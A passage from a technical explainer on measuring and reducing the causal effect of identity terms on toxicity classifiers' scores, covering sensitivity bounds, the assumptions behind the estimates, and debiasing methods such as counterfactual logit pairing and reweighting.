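For example, suppose the analyst overlooked a confounder, the tone of comments in ordinary threads. Adjusting for tone would lower the ATE from 18 points to 10, so the bias is 8 points. Tone would explain 5.5% of the remaining variation in flags, which makes C_Y 0.24, and it would change the weights enough to make C_D 0.72. Their product is 0.17, and the bound on the bias is 21 points. This is larger than the 18-point estimate, so the bound allows for a reversed sign, even though the adjusted ATE is still positive. The bound is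 so much larger than the actual bias because it assumes the worst possible relationship between the two kinds of error.

Lin and colleagues tested the approach on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, for which a clinical trial provided a benchmark. They represented the posts in about a dozen ways, from simple word categories to large embeddings. One large embedding, MPNet, had by far the worst overlap. Compressing it and another embedding, RoBERTa, to 200 numbers each moved both estimates from outside the trial's confidence interval to inside it. Compression takes little computation, so it is worth trying on other texts. But every interval from the Reddit data included zero, and we can't tell from these data which representation was best.

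C_Y and C_D are unknown for language that the analysis has missed, so Lin and colleagues suggest a comparison with language that it has captured. They removed categories such as exercise and healing from one representation, and in another test they hid the drug names and body weights in the posts themselves. Each time, they measured how much explanatory power was lost. Omitting language of similar importance would not have biased their estimate enough to reverse its sign. An auditor studying "gay" could do the same with tone or topic, then judge whether anything still missing is likely to matter more than tone or topic does.

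## The assumptions and how far they can be checked

The bound that Lin and colleagues derive covers the bias from leaving out language that matters. Besides overlap, the estimated effect of an identity term depends on four assumptions:

1. Adding or removing the term means one definite change.
2. The analyst has adjusted for every confounder, including any outside the text.
3. The analyst has recorded correctly which texts received the treatment.
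4. The treatment of one text does not affect the outcome of another.

An analyst can investigate the first, third and fourth assumptions by reading the texts and looking at how the texts are connected. The second is the hardest to check, because the evidence against it would be in data nobody collected.

### One term, several treatments

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, explains that a treatment must be comparable for every unit that receives it, no matter how the unit came to receive it. Removing "gay" from a sentence can mean deleting the word, replacing it or rewriting the sentence, and tests by Fryer and colleagues showed how much this choice can change the estimate. An analyst who edits texts can at least choose the kind of edit in advance and report results for several kinds.

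In comments that people wrote themselves, the writers have already chosen how to use the term. Suppose that half of the forum's 400 ordinary comments with the term use it as a self-description, and the classifier flags 10% of these. The other half use it as an insult, and the classifier flags 40%. Compared with the 5% flag rate without the term, the effect is 5 percentage points for self-descriptions and 35 for insults, which average to the same 20 points as before. On another forum, where 90% of uses are self-descriptions and the rest are insults, the same classifier would show an effect of 8 points. A researcher could detect this difference by reading a sample of comments and sorting them by use, although some uses may be too rare for a separate estimate.

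The same edit can have different effects in different sentences. Garg and colleagues point out that swapping "black" for "white" turns "black power" into "white power", a slogan with a very different meaning. Because effects vary in this way, *When do Words Matter?* (2018) estimates separately for each sentence how changing one word affects readers' perceptions. An average over all sentences is still well defined, but it can hide these differences.

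### Whether identity can be a cause

The problem is more serious when the treatment is a person's identity. Many statisticians accept only treatments that someone could, at least in principle, apply to the same unit. Race doesn't fit this rule easily because it has influenced a person's schooling, income, neighbourhood and speech since birth. Nobody can change it in adulthood and leave the rest of the person as they were.

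Kohler-Hausmann, who teaches law and sociology at Yale, thinks researchers can work around this practical limit and that the real difficulty is conceptual. If race is a social construction, a racial category consists of the history, institutions and meanings attached to it, and holding those fixed leaves nothing to vary. She compares this to asking for the effect of being Germany instead of Uruguay after removing each country's history, language and institutions. She concludes that discrimination cannot be defined as the causal effect of race, and that identifying it requires a moral theory of fair treatment.

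Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, study perceptions of race, so nobody's race has to be changed. The unit is the decision-maker, such as an employer, and the treatment is the race that the employer perceives. Treatment begins when the employer first perceives an applicant's race, so the applicant's schooling comes before treatment and the analyst can adjust for it. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a ‘Bundle of Sticks’*, divide race into elements, some of which a researcher can vary, such as a name, neighbourhood or dialect. They prefer to call the treatment a signal, because a researcher controls what people see but not what they conclude from it.

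Researchers use this approach in audit studies, where they send employers applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), many researchers consider such studies the gold standard for detecting discrimination, and the same causal idea appears in US law and in fairness criteria for algorithms.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply that perceiving a person's race changes how the decision-maker interprets everything else. Suppose a prosecutor reads the files of a Black suspect and a white suspect, neither of whom has been arrested before. If the prosecutor believes that Black people run a higher risk of arrest, the Black suspect's clean record is more surprising, so the same record means something different to the prosecutor in each file. Deciding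 which features should match is therefore partly a moral choice, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state that choice openly. They do not claim that empirical tests of discrimination are impossible.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument is stronger against treating a causal effect as proof of discrimination than against the effect being well defined. The difference between the prosecutor's decisions on the two files is a definite quantity, whatever mental process produced it. They even write a formula for it, in which the treatment includes perceived race and its influence on how the prosecutor reads the record.

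Garg and colleagues answer the objection by pointing out that they change words in a text, not people's identities. This is a good answer for classifier scores, because an analyst can run the classifier on both versions of any text. It does not answer the objection for measures that treat a person's race or gender as the cause.

| Measure | What changes | What the objection still affects |
|---|---|---|
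| Classifier score after a swap | A word | Whether the two texts deserve the same score |
| Human label with and without the term | A word, and how annotators read the rest | Also any attempt to separate the group from its associations |
| "Likes" for a post with a male or female icon | A signal of identity | Also any attempt to separate the group from its associations |
| FACE or FACT applied to people | A person's race or gender | The definition of the effect |
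| Counterfactual fairness for people | Identity and whatever depends on it | The definition of the effect |

A study of identity can sometimes be restated as a study of a signal of that identity. In Betti and colleagues' study of moral verdicts on Reddit, readers usually learned a poster's gender from a tag such as "F26". The effect of changing that tag to "M26" is well defined, even if the effect of the poster being a woman is not.

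### Errors in recording the treatment

Word lists that pick out mentions of a group usually have few false matches but miss many mentions, as Pryzant and colleagues note. For a rarely mentioned group, the false matches can still do more damage. Suppose 2% of comments mention a group and the list misses half of them. Only about 1% of the comments that the list leaves out mention the group, so the estimated effect shrinks by about 1%. If a fifth of the list's matches refer to something else, the effect shrinks by 20%. (Both figures assume that the error rates are the same in every context.)

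The guarantee that errors only shrink an effect requires the effect to have the same sign in every text. Suppose mentioning a group raises the flag rate by 10 points in half of the texts and lowers it by 8 points in the rest, so the true average effect is +1 point. If errors shrink the positive effect by 40% and leave the negative one unchanged, the estimate is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 8 = −1 point.

The guarantee also requires adjusting for the confounding part of the text. Pryzant and colleagues tested this with Amazon reviews and simulated clicks, where a positive review lowered the chance of a click by 15 points. Adjusting only for the type of product gave an estimate of +6.3. Their full method, which also adjusted for the text and used a classifier to find positive reviews that the word list had missed, gave +0.5 with a standard error of 1.3. It removed the misleading positive effect but did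 not detect the large negative one. In another test, every method became unreliable when fewer than about 80% of the treatment labels were correct.

Hand-checking can correct some of these errors. *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference* (Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze, 2018) warns against treating a classifier's output as the truth and shows how to use its known error rates instead. The error rates may depend on the outcome, so the analyst should check flagged and unflagged texts separately.

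For example, suppose a word list had produced the forum's 400 matches in ordinary threads, of which 100 were flagged. Someone checks them by hand and finds that 10% of the flagged matches and 30% of the unflagged ones don't refer to the group. That leaves 90 flagged mentions and 210 unflagged ones, a flag rate of 30% instead of 25%. Counting the false matches as non-mentions raises the flag rate for non-mentions only from 5% to 5.1%. The effect in ordinary threads is then about 25 points instead of 20, and the ATE for the forum rises from 18 to about 22.

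Readers may also perceive something that the writer did not intend. Pryzant and colleagues could reasonably ignore this problem in their test because reviewers had stated their opinion with a star rating, but forum comments have no such rating. An analyst can ask annotators which group they think a comment refers to and whether it uses the term as an insult. Disagreement among them would be a warning sign, but they could all agree and still have misunderstood the writer.

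### Replies and other links between comments

A comment containing an identity term may provoke hostile replies. If moderators remove those replies, the term in the first comment has affected the outcomes of other comments, which statisticians call *interference*.

Interference can make an effect look too small. In the forum's heated threads, 70% of comments with the term are flagged and 60% of the 1,000 comments without it are, a difference of 10 points. Suppose 400 of the comments without the term are replies to comments with it, and that this raises the replies' flag rate by 10 points. Without that increase, 560 comments would have been flagged instead of 600. If comments with the term are not themselves affected by other comments, the term raises a comment's flag rate by 70 − 56 = 14 points relative to a thread where nobody uses it.

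Interference between comments doesn't arise when the analyst edits a fixed text and rescores it with a classifier that reads one comment at a time. It can arise if the classifier also reads earlier comments in the thread, or if the outcome is a decision by moderators who do. Analysts can look for interference by comparing comments that follow a use of the term with similar comments that don't. They can also restrict the study to the first comment in each thread, or treat whole threads as the units. Using whole threads captures the effect on replies, but it leaves far fewer units and changes the estimand.

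### Confounders outside the text

Confounders outside the text are a problem for human decisions, but not for the scores of a classifier that reads only the text. A moderator may know that an author has been banned before, and previously banned authors may also use the term more often. If a dataset combines two platforms, one may have both more discussion of gay people and stricter moderators. A comment's wording may not reveal the author's history or the platform.

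The text may still contain clues about an unmeasured confounder. In *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods*, Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2021) consider a medical study in which patients' socioeconomic status is a confounder but appears only indirectly, in doctors' notes. Adjusting for the notes is enough if they reveal status perfectly, but no method can remove the confounding if they contain no information about it. Most real texts are somewhere in between, and analysts cannot tell from the data alone how much confounding remains, so they rely on indirect checks.

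### Neutral words as placebos

A *placebo treatment* is one that should have no effect. For text, the analyst applies the same method to a neutral word and checks whether the estimate is close to zero. Bansal and Sharma's method passed this check for "guys" and "president", but these words were an easier test because the raw gaps for "gay" and "black" were two to four times as large as theirs.

A good placebo should be about as common as the identity term and occur in similar contexts. For the forum's term, the placebo would be a harmless word that appears in half of heated comments and a twentieth of ordinary ones. If this word still had an estimated effect of 8 points after adjusting for thread type, the analyst would suspect a missing confounder, such as tone.

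Using many placebo words also shows roughly how large the method's errors typically are. If 20 placebo words gave estimates between −3 and 4 points, errors of that kind could hardly explain an effect of 18 points, but they could if the estimates ranged from −10 to 20. However, placebos cannot detect a confounder that is specific to the identity term. For example, people who are hostile to gay people may use "gay" more often without using any of the neutral words more often.

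### Synthetic text with a known effect

Wood-Doughty and colleagues tested estimation methods on machine-generated text, for which they knew the true effect. The treatment raised the probability of the outcome by 10 percentage points, but an analyst who ignored a hidden confounder would have estimated a 10-point decrease. The confounder affected which words appeared in the text. They generated three kinds of text: random sequences from a 16-word vocabulary, word lists from a topic model, and sentences from a small version of GPT-2.

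They then compared each method's error in the estimated effect with the accuracy of its text classifier. For propensity matching and IPW, the classifier predicted the treatment. For a third method, measurement-error correction, the classifier was trained on labelled examples to predict the confounder. The table gives the correlations, where a negative number means that methods tended to have smaller errors when their classifiers were more accurate.

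| Type of text | Propensity matching | IPW | Measurement-error correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-word vocabulary | −0.23 | −0.43 | −0.57 |
| Topic model | −0.14 | 0.06 | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.57 |

As the text became more realistic, the propensity model's accuracy stopped being a useful guide to the quality of matching and IPW estimates. Both methods depend on the correct probability of treatment given the confounder, which a classifier can get wrong even when it predicts the treatment well. On the GPT-2 text, the average error of IPW was between 9 and 20 points, depending on how strongly the confounder affected the words, compared with 20 points for an estimate that ignored the text. High accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is correct.

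Measurement-error correction did better, with average errors of 1 to 10 points, but it needs labels for the confounder. With about 200 fully labelled examples, ignoring the text and adjusting directly for the labelled confounder worked about as well. This suggests that a practical option for forum comments is to have people label the tone of a few hundred and adjust for it. The sample would have to include extra comments with the identity term, because a term that occurs in 2% of comments would appear in only about four of 200 random ones.

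Unlike in an audit of identity terms, the treatment in the experiment was outside the text. The classifiers were also simple and ignored word order, so stronger models might do better. More generally, Wood-Doughty and colleagues warn that researchers often design synthetic data to show the strengths of their own method. A method that fails on synthetic text is suspect, but one that succeeds may still fail on real comments.

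### Bounds under hidden confounding

*Sensitivity analysis* estimates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, apply it to fairness measures. They point out that existing methods, including those of Khademi and colleagues, commonly assume no hidden confounding.

Their approach uses a number Γ (gamma) to limit the strength of the confounder. In the simplest case, with a treatment that is either present or absent, the limit is

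1/Γ ≤ odds of the term given x and u / odds of the term given x ≤ Γ

where x is the recorded context and u is the hidden confounder. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. With Γ = 2, knowing the confounder could at most double or halve the odds that a comment contains the term.

This limits how much the missing potential outcomes can differ from the observed ones. Suppose a share p of the comments with the term in some context are flagged. If the other comments there had contained the term, their flag rate would have been

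at most the smaller of Γp and 1 − (1 − p)/Γ

at least the larger of p/Γ and 1 − Γ(1 − p)

In the forum's ordinary threads, p is 25%. With Γ = 2, the 7,600 comments without the term would have had a flag rate between 12.5% and 50% if they had contained it. The same calculation for the other groups gives ranges for the ATE and the ATT, which FACE and FACT require to be zero.

| Γ | ATE in points (FACE) | ATT in points (FACT) |
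|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 12.9 |
| 1.5 | 8.7 to 30.6 | 2.6 to 27.6 |
| 2 | 3.3 to 41.6 | −2.9 to 35.0 |
| 3 | −2.4 to 62.1 | −9.0 to 42.4 |

With Γ = 2, the forum's classifier still fails FACE whatever the hidden confounder is, but it might satisfy FACT. The ATT is more sensitive because it depends mainly on heated threads, where the estimated effect is only 10 points. The range for the ATE first includes zero when Γ is about 2.4. These ranges leave out sampling error, which would widen them.

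Schröder and colleagues derive their main bounds for direct, indirect and spurious effects. These effects are harder to bound than FACE because each may involve two different interventions at once, such as changing a person's race while keeping their criminal record as it would have been without the change. FACE compares two ordinary interventions, so the simpler calculation above is enough. Schröder and colleagues also state that their framework can be extended to other fairness measures.

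Choosing Γ is the difficult part, but the choice can be guided by how strongly a recorded feature predicts the term. In the earlier tone example, the odds that a comment contained the term were 400 to 7,600, or 0.053, among ordinary comments and 200 to 760, or 0.263, among quarrelsome ones, five times as high. An analyst who had overlooked tone would therefore have needed Γ = 5 to allow for it, and the range for the ATE would have included zero. Yet adjusting for tone lowers the ATE only to 10 points. The range is so wide because it covers the worst case, in which the confounder is related to the flags in whatever way would bias the estimate most, and tone's relation to the flags is less extreme than that.

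## What the estimated effect says about fairness, and how it is used in training

An average effect of 18 percentage points describes how the forum's classifier responds to an identity term, but it doesn't show whether the extra flags are mistakes, because the calculation doesn't use human labels. Most fairness criteria for classifiers concern mistakes. A widely used one, *equality of odds*, requires every group to have the same true positive rate (the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags) and the same false positive rate (the share of harmless comments that it flags). In studies of text, a comment usually counts towards a group if it mentions that group.

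### Zero effect and equal error rates

A classifier can satisfy equality of odds without ignoring identity terms, and vice versa. Garg and colleagues show this with two hypothetical terms that never occur in the same contexts. Suppose people write "gay" only in comments about marriage and "Muslim" only in comments about religion. A classifier that labels all of these comments correctly has equal error rates for both groups, but it might get every comment wrong once the terms are swapped. Another classifier might ignore both terms, so that swapping them has no effect, but label every comment about marriage correctly and every comment about religion incorrectly. Its error rates would then be as unequal as possible.

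The classifier that fails only on swapped comments makes no mistakes on current texts, so its fault matters only if people start using the terms in new contexts. Weighting could not detect the fault because there is no overlap, so an auditor would have to edit the texts to find it.

The contexts don't have to be completely separate. Suppose that half of the example forum's heated comments and 95% of its ordinary ones are harmless, with or without the term. A classifier ignores the term, but it wrongly flags 30% of harmless comments in heated threads and 2% in ordinary ones. Its false positive rate is 17.9% for comments with the term and 3.8% for the others, because people use the term mostly in heated threads. Removing the term would not prevent any flags, but harmless comments that contain it are still flagged at nearly five times the rate of those that don't. The remedy is to improve how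 the classifier judges comments in heated threads.

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, found a similar conflict in photographs. They used an image-editing model to change the apparent sex of the people shown, and penalised a classifier for treating the original and edited versions differently. When the task was to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits, the share of pairs that received different predictions fell from 10.3% to 2.5%. But the largest gap between the sexes in true-positive or false-positive rates, which equality of odds compares, rose from 47.1 to 51.0 percentage points.

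They attribute this to features such as hair length, which correlate with the edited characteristics but are not caused by them. They also prove that if editing has no effect on a classifier, the remaining gap cannot exceed how much its predictions vary with such features. The type of thread plays the same role in the forum. Jung and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Anthis and Veitch that a zero effect does imply equality of odds under certain conditions. One of these, which identity terms rarely meet, is that there is no confounding between the attribute and the rest of the input.

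### Statistical and causal gender bias measured together

Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, measured both kinds of bias in the same classifiers. Some classifiers predicted people's occupations from nearly 400,000 online biographies covering 28 occupations. Others detected toxicity in about 59,000 comments from CivilComments that mentioned women or men.

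Their statistical gap compares texts about women with texts about men. Their causal gap compares two versions of the same text, one with female words and one with male words. For an occupation y, the gaps are

statistical gap = E[Ŷ = y | G = female, Y = y] − E[Ŷ = y | G = male, Y = y]

causal gap = E[Ŷ = y | do(G = female), Y = y] − E[Ŷ = y | do(G = male), Y = y]

where Y is the person's actual occupation, Ŷ is the prediction, and each E[Ŷ = y | …] is the share of people in that occupation whom the classifier recognises.

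The two gaps sometimes had opposite signs. A model based on word counts recognised female DJs 11.5 points less often than male DJs, but female words raised its success rate by 0.8 points when the rest of the biography stayed the same. When Chen and colleagues set the model's weights for gendered words to zero, the causal gap disappeared for every occupation. Most occupations still had a statistical gap because biographies of women and men also differ in other ways.

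They then retrained the language model BERT using several methods for reducing bias. *Counterfactual augmentation* adds a copy of each training text with the gendered words swapped and the label unchanged. Oversampling, undersampling and reweighting do not change the texts, but balance the groups by repeating, dropping or weighting examples. The table gives the results in percentage points. For biographies, each figure is the root mean square of the gaps across occupations. For comments, it is the flag rate for women minus the flag rate for men.

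| Training method | Biographies, statistical | Biographies, causal | Comments, statistical | Comments, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 | 1.5 | −2.8 | +0.9 |
| Augmentation | 6.5 | 0.1 | −3.0 | +0.3 |
| Oversampling | 6.2 | 0.8 | −1.2 | +1.3 |
| Undersampling | 5.3 | 0.6 | −1.5 | +1.7 |
| Reweighting | 4.6 | 0.4 | −1.4 | +1.4 |
| Oversampling and augmentation | 5.5 | 0.1 | −2.1 | +0.2 |
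| Undersampling and augmentation | 4.7 | 0.1 | −1.9 | +0.1 |
| Reweighting and augmentation | 4.6 | 0.1 | −1.8 | +0.3 |

On the biographies, augmentation nearly eliminated the causal gap but did little to reduce the statistical one, while reweighting reduced both. On the comments, the three balancing methods roughly halved the statistical gap but widened the causal one. Raters had marked 12.1% of the training comments about men as toxic, compared with 10.0% of those about women, so balancing gives more weight to toxic comments about women and less to toxic comments about men. This probably widened the causal gap because it makes female words stronger evidence of toxicity for any given wording, and the ordinary model already flagged comments slightly more often when they contained female words.

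These label rates also mean that a perfect classifier would flag comments about women roughly 2.1 points less often. The target for the statistical gap should therefore be this difference rather than zero, and the combined methods came closest to it. On the biographies, reweighting with augmentation kept the statistical gap as low as reweighting alone and the causal gap as low as augmentation alone, with no loss of accuracy, but a statistical gap of 4.6 points remained. The experiments cover only two genders, so it isn't clear how well the combination would work for the dozens of identity terms in a typical audit.

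### When a difference in score is justified

Requiring a zero effect assumes that a text deserves the same score whichever group it names. Garg and colleagues give the counterexample of "That's so gay", which is a common insult and should score higher than "That's so straight", which is not. Stereotypes raise the same problem, because a remark may demean one group and mean nothing when applied to another. A classifier that must score both versions alike will either miss the insult or flag the harmless version. Missing the insult leaves gay people with less protection, although the rule was meant to protect them. Garg and colleagues therefore propose requiring equal scores only for pairs that deserve them.

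Under a related legal doctrine, *business necessity*, an employer may use a criterion that affects groups differently if the job requires it. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) builds this idea into a method for generating text. In its example, an analyst who creates fictional job applicants removes the direct effect of sex on employment and salary but keeps the effect through education. The data don't determine which effects to allow, so the analyst has to choose.

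The operator has to make a similar choice between uses of an identity term. In the earlier example of ordinary threads, the term raised the flag rate by 5 points in self-descriptions and by 35 points in insults, an average of 20. If the insults deserve their extra flags, only the 5-point increase in self-descriptions is a fault. A classifier with a 20-point effect on self-descriptions and none on insults would then be much worse, although its average effect could be nearly as low as 10 points.

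### Annotators' bias and the classifier's own

An effect on the classifier's score may also come from the human labels used in training. It helps to divide the effect into three parts:

effect on the score = justified effect + annotators' bias + error added by the classifier

The first two parts add up to the effect on the human label. In the earlier example of "kill", the classifier added about 2.7 points. If a classifier's effect for "gay" equalled the 22.3 points estimated for the label, the classifier would add nothing, but it would still reproduce any prejudice the annotators had.

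Equality of odds can't reveal bias in the labels, because it assumes they are correct. If annotators wrongly mark a fifth of gay people's self-descriptions as toxic, and a classifier flags exactly those comments, its measured false positive rate is zero. A test for a zero effect on the score would detect the problem because it doesn't use the labels. For the same reason, a classifier that correctly treats "That's so gay" as an insult would also fail the test.

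More data with the same kind of labels would not separate justified effects from prejudice. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, prove that an analyst can recover a feature's effect on the label if the label depends only on the text and the analyst knows how the text would change with the feature. That result covers how annotators respond to a word. Judging whether they respond correctly also requires clear labelling rules and probably new annotators.

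### Hiding the terms and pairing the scores

The simplest way to remove an effect during training is to hide the identity terms behind a single placeholder, which Garg and colleagues call *blindness*. They compared it with counterfactual augmentation and with their own method, *counterfactual logit pairing*. A logit is the logarithm of the odds that the classifier assigns to toxicity. Logit pairing adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss J whenever a text and its edited copy get different logits:

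loss = Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E|g(x) − g(x′)|

Here g(x) is the logit for the original text, x′ is a copy with a different identity term, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The next table gives the counterfactual token fairness gap for harmless forum comments. This gap is the average size of the change in score after a swap. The last two columns give the average difference in error rates between pairs of terms.

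| Training method | Gap, terms used in training | Gap, other terms | Difference in false positive rates | Difference in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
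| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Strong logit pairing almost eliminated the gap for the terms used in training, and all the methods ranked toxic comments above harmless ones about as well as ordinary training did. Logit pairing also produced lower toxicity scores than blindness. With λ = 5, "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both scored 0.14, compared with 0.61 under the blind model. The benefit barely extended to terms left out of training, so an operator would need a long, up-to-date list of identity terms.

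Both blindness and strong pairing made false positive rates more equal and true positive rates less equal. Both also led models to miss more abuse. Among test comments with identity terms, the model with λ = 5 missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary model had caught, and caught only 20 that the ordinary model had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 were cases like "That's so gay", where the comment is toxic because of the particular group it names, and that the other 56 were not.

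Garg and colleagues tried to avoid this cost by applying the penalty only to harmless comments, where unequal pairs should be rarer, but the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. Training had made the network's internal representations of the identity terms nearly identical, so the classifier could hardly tell the groups apart in any comment. Augmentation can have the opposite effect on toxic text. When Bauer and colleagues added swapped texts to their Dutch training data, scores became more consistent for harmless sentences but less consistent for toxic ones.

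### Weighting the training texts

Zhang and colleagues leave the texts unchanged and weight them by

w = Q(y) / P(y | z)

where P(y | z) is the share of comments with identity term z that have label y, and Q(y) is the share the analyst wants, normally the share in the whole collection. For toxic comments containing "gay" in the Wikipedia data, these shares are 57.4% and 9.6%. Ignoring the other information that the researchers put into z, a toxic comment containing "gay" gets a weight of 0.096/0.574 = 0.17, and a harmless one gets 0.904/0.426 = 2.12. After weighting, 9.6% of the comments containing "gay" are toxic.

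Zhang and colleagues justify the weights by assuming that the data are a biased selection from an ideal world in which identity terms and toxicity are unrelated, and that the selection depends only on the label and the term, not on the rest of the text. Both assumptions are doubtful. People may attack some groups more often than others, and a collection that favours heated threads selects on context. The weights remove the raw association between term and label, but this can increase the causal effect, as the experiment with comments about women and men showed.

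On Dixon and colleagues' template sentences, weighting reduced the differences in false positive rates between terms by 35%, compared with 29% for adding harmless Wikipedia passages. For false negative rates, the reductions were 32% and 16%. These are good results for a method that needs no new data. But the templates pair every term equally often with toxic and harmless wording, so the test matches the ideal conditions assumed by the method.

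*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) tested a related scheme on comments from CivilComments. It gave more weight to rare combinations of identity and label. The chance that a harmless comment about gay or lesbian people would score below a toxic comment that mentioned no group rose from 80% to 92%. However, 4.3% of these harmless comments scored above 0.99, compared with none after ordinary training. That is only four or five comments, but the same happened to harmless comments about white people and Muslims. A site that automatically removes comments with very high scores would delete them, so weighting could badly harm a few users while helping most.

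### Constraining the estimated effect

Propensity scores can also be used in training. Ogura and Takeda (2020), in *Convex Fairness Constrained Model Using Causal Effect Estimators*, minimise the ordinary loss while constraining the normalised IPW estimate of the effect on the model's predictions to zero. The propensity score depends only on *explanatory features*, which the analyst accepts as legitimate reasons for a difference. They also give a doubly robust version. In the forum, a rule requiring equal flag rates would remove the whole raw gap of 45.7 points, while this constraint would remove only the 18 points that the term causes.

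Ogura and Takeda developed the method for linear models, and applying it to text would be harder. The method constrains only the average effect, so a penalty in one context can cancel a bonus in another. Poor overlap is also a risk. In the sparse forum, 40 comments represent 8,000, so a neural network could satisfy the constraint largely by adjusting its scores for those 40.

### Matching the effect on the label

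Bansal and Sharma argue that a model's learned effect should equal the feature's estimated effect on the label, which need not be zero. If τ is the estimated effect, the training loss can include the penalty

λ (f(X, 1) − f(X, 0) − τ)²

In practice, the researchers used augmentation instead. They copied each training text with the feature added or removed, then changed some of the copies' labels at random so that the share of toxic labels shifted by τ. Suppose adding a word raises the probability of a toxic label by 15.8 points, and half of the texts without it are harmless. The method relabels 15.8/50, or about 32%, of the harmless copies as toxic. It chooses these copies without considering context, so a friendly comment is as likely to be relabeled toxic as a hostile one.

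They tested this on the skewed CivilComments sample in which the feature was the word "kill". The table gives the accuracy of BERT models on four groups: toxic and harmless comments, each with and without the word.

| Training method | All comments | Average of the four groups | Harmless comments with "kill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.4% | 65.2% | 5.8% |
| Effect matched to the estimate | 79.7% | 66.3% | 10.1% |
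| Effect set to zero | 78.9% | 65.9% | 11.6% |
| Word deleted | 78.4% | 66.0% | 15.2% |
| Balanced subsample | 77.3% | 67.5% | 28.3% |
| Emphasis on the worst group | 73.2% | 67.1% | 44.9% |

Matching the effect gave the best overall accuracy, but its lead over standard training was only 0.3 points across three runs, which could easily be chance. The 1.0-point gain in average group accuracy is also fragile, because it comes entirely from harmless comments containing "kill", where accuracy rose from 5.8% to 10.1% (last column). Those percentages fit a group of just 46 test comments, in which case the improvement amounts to two more comments classified correctly per run. The matched model still misjudged about 90% of this group, so most of the misleading correlation remained.

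The case for a nonzero target is also stronger for "kill" than for an identity term. Threats often contain "kill", and the model with a matched effect was 0.8 points more accurate overall than the one with a zero effect. For "gay", matching would train the classifier towards the 22.3-point effect on the label, including any prejudice behind it. Accuracy would be a poor basis for choosing the target there, because a model that did not copy the annotators' bias would be less accurate against their labels. Bansal and Sharma accept this point and suggest setting τ to zero when fairness requires it.

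Kumar and colleagues prove that a simplified linear version of their method picks the right classifier even with imprecise estimates, as long as the estimates rank genuine causes of the label above misleading features. In this version, the penalty on each feature is one divided by the size of its estimated effect. But annotators' bias can make this ranking wrong. The estimated effect of "gay" was almost four times that of "hate", so the penalty on using "hate" as evidence of toxicity would be almost four times the penalty on using "gay".

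A zero target avoids copying that bias, but it makes the classifier miss insults that depend on the group named. An operator could instead have new annotators judge matched pairs of sentences under explicit rules, and use the effects measured from their judgments as targets. Insults and self-descriptions would need separate targets, since a single target for "gay" would be too high for "I am a gay man" and too low for "That's so gay".
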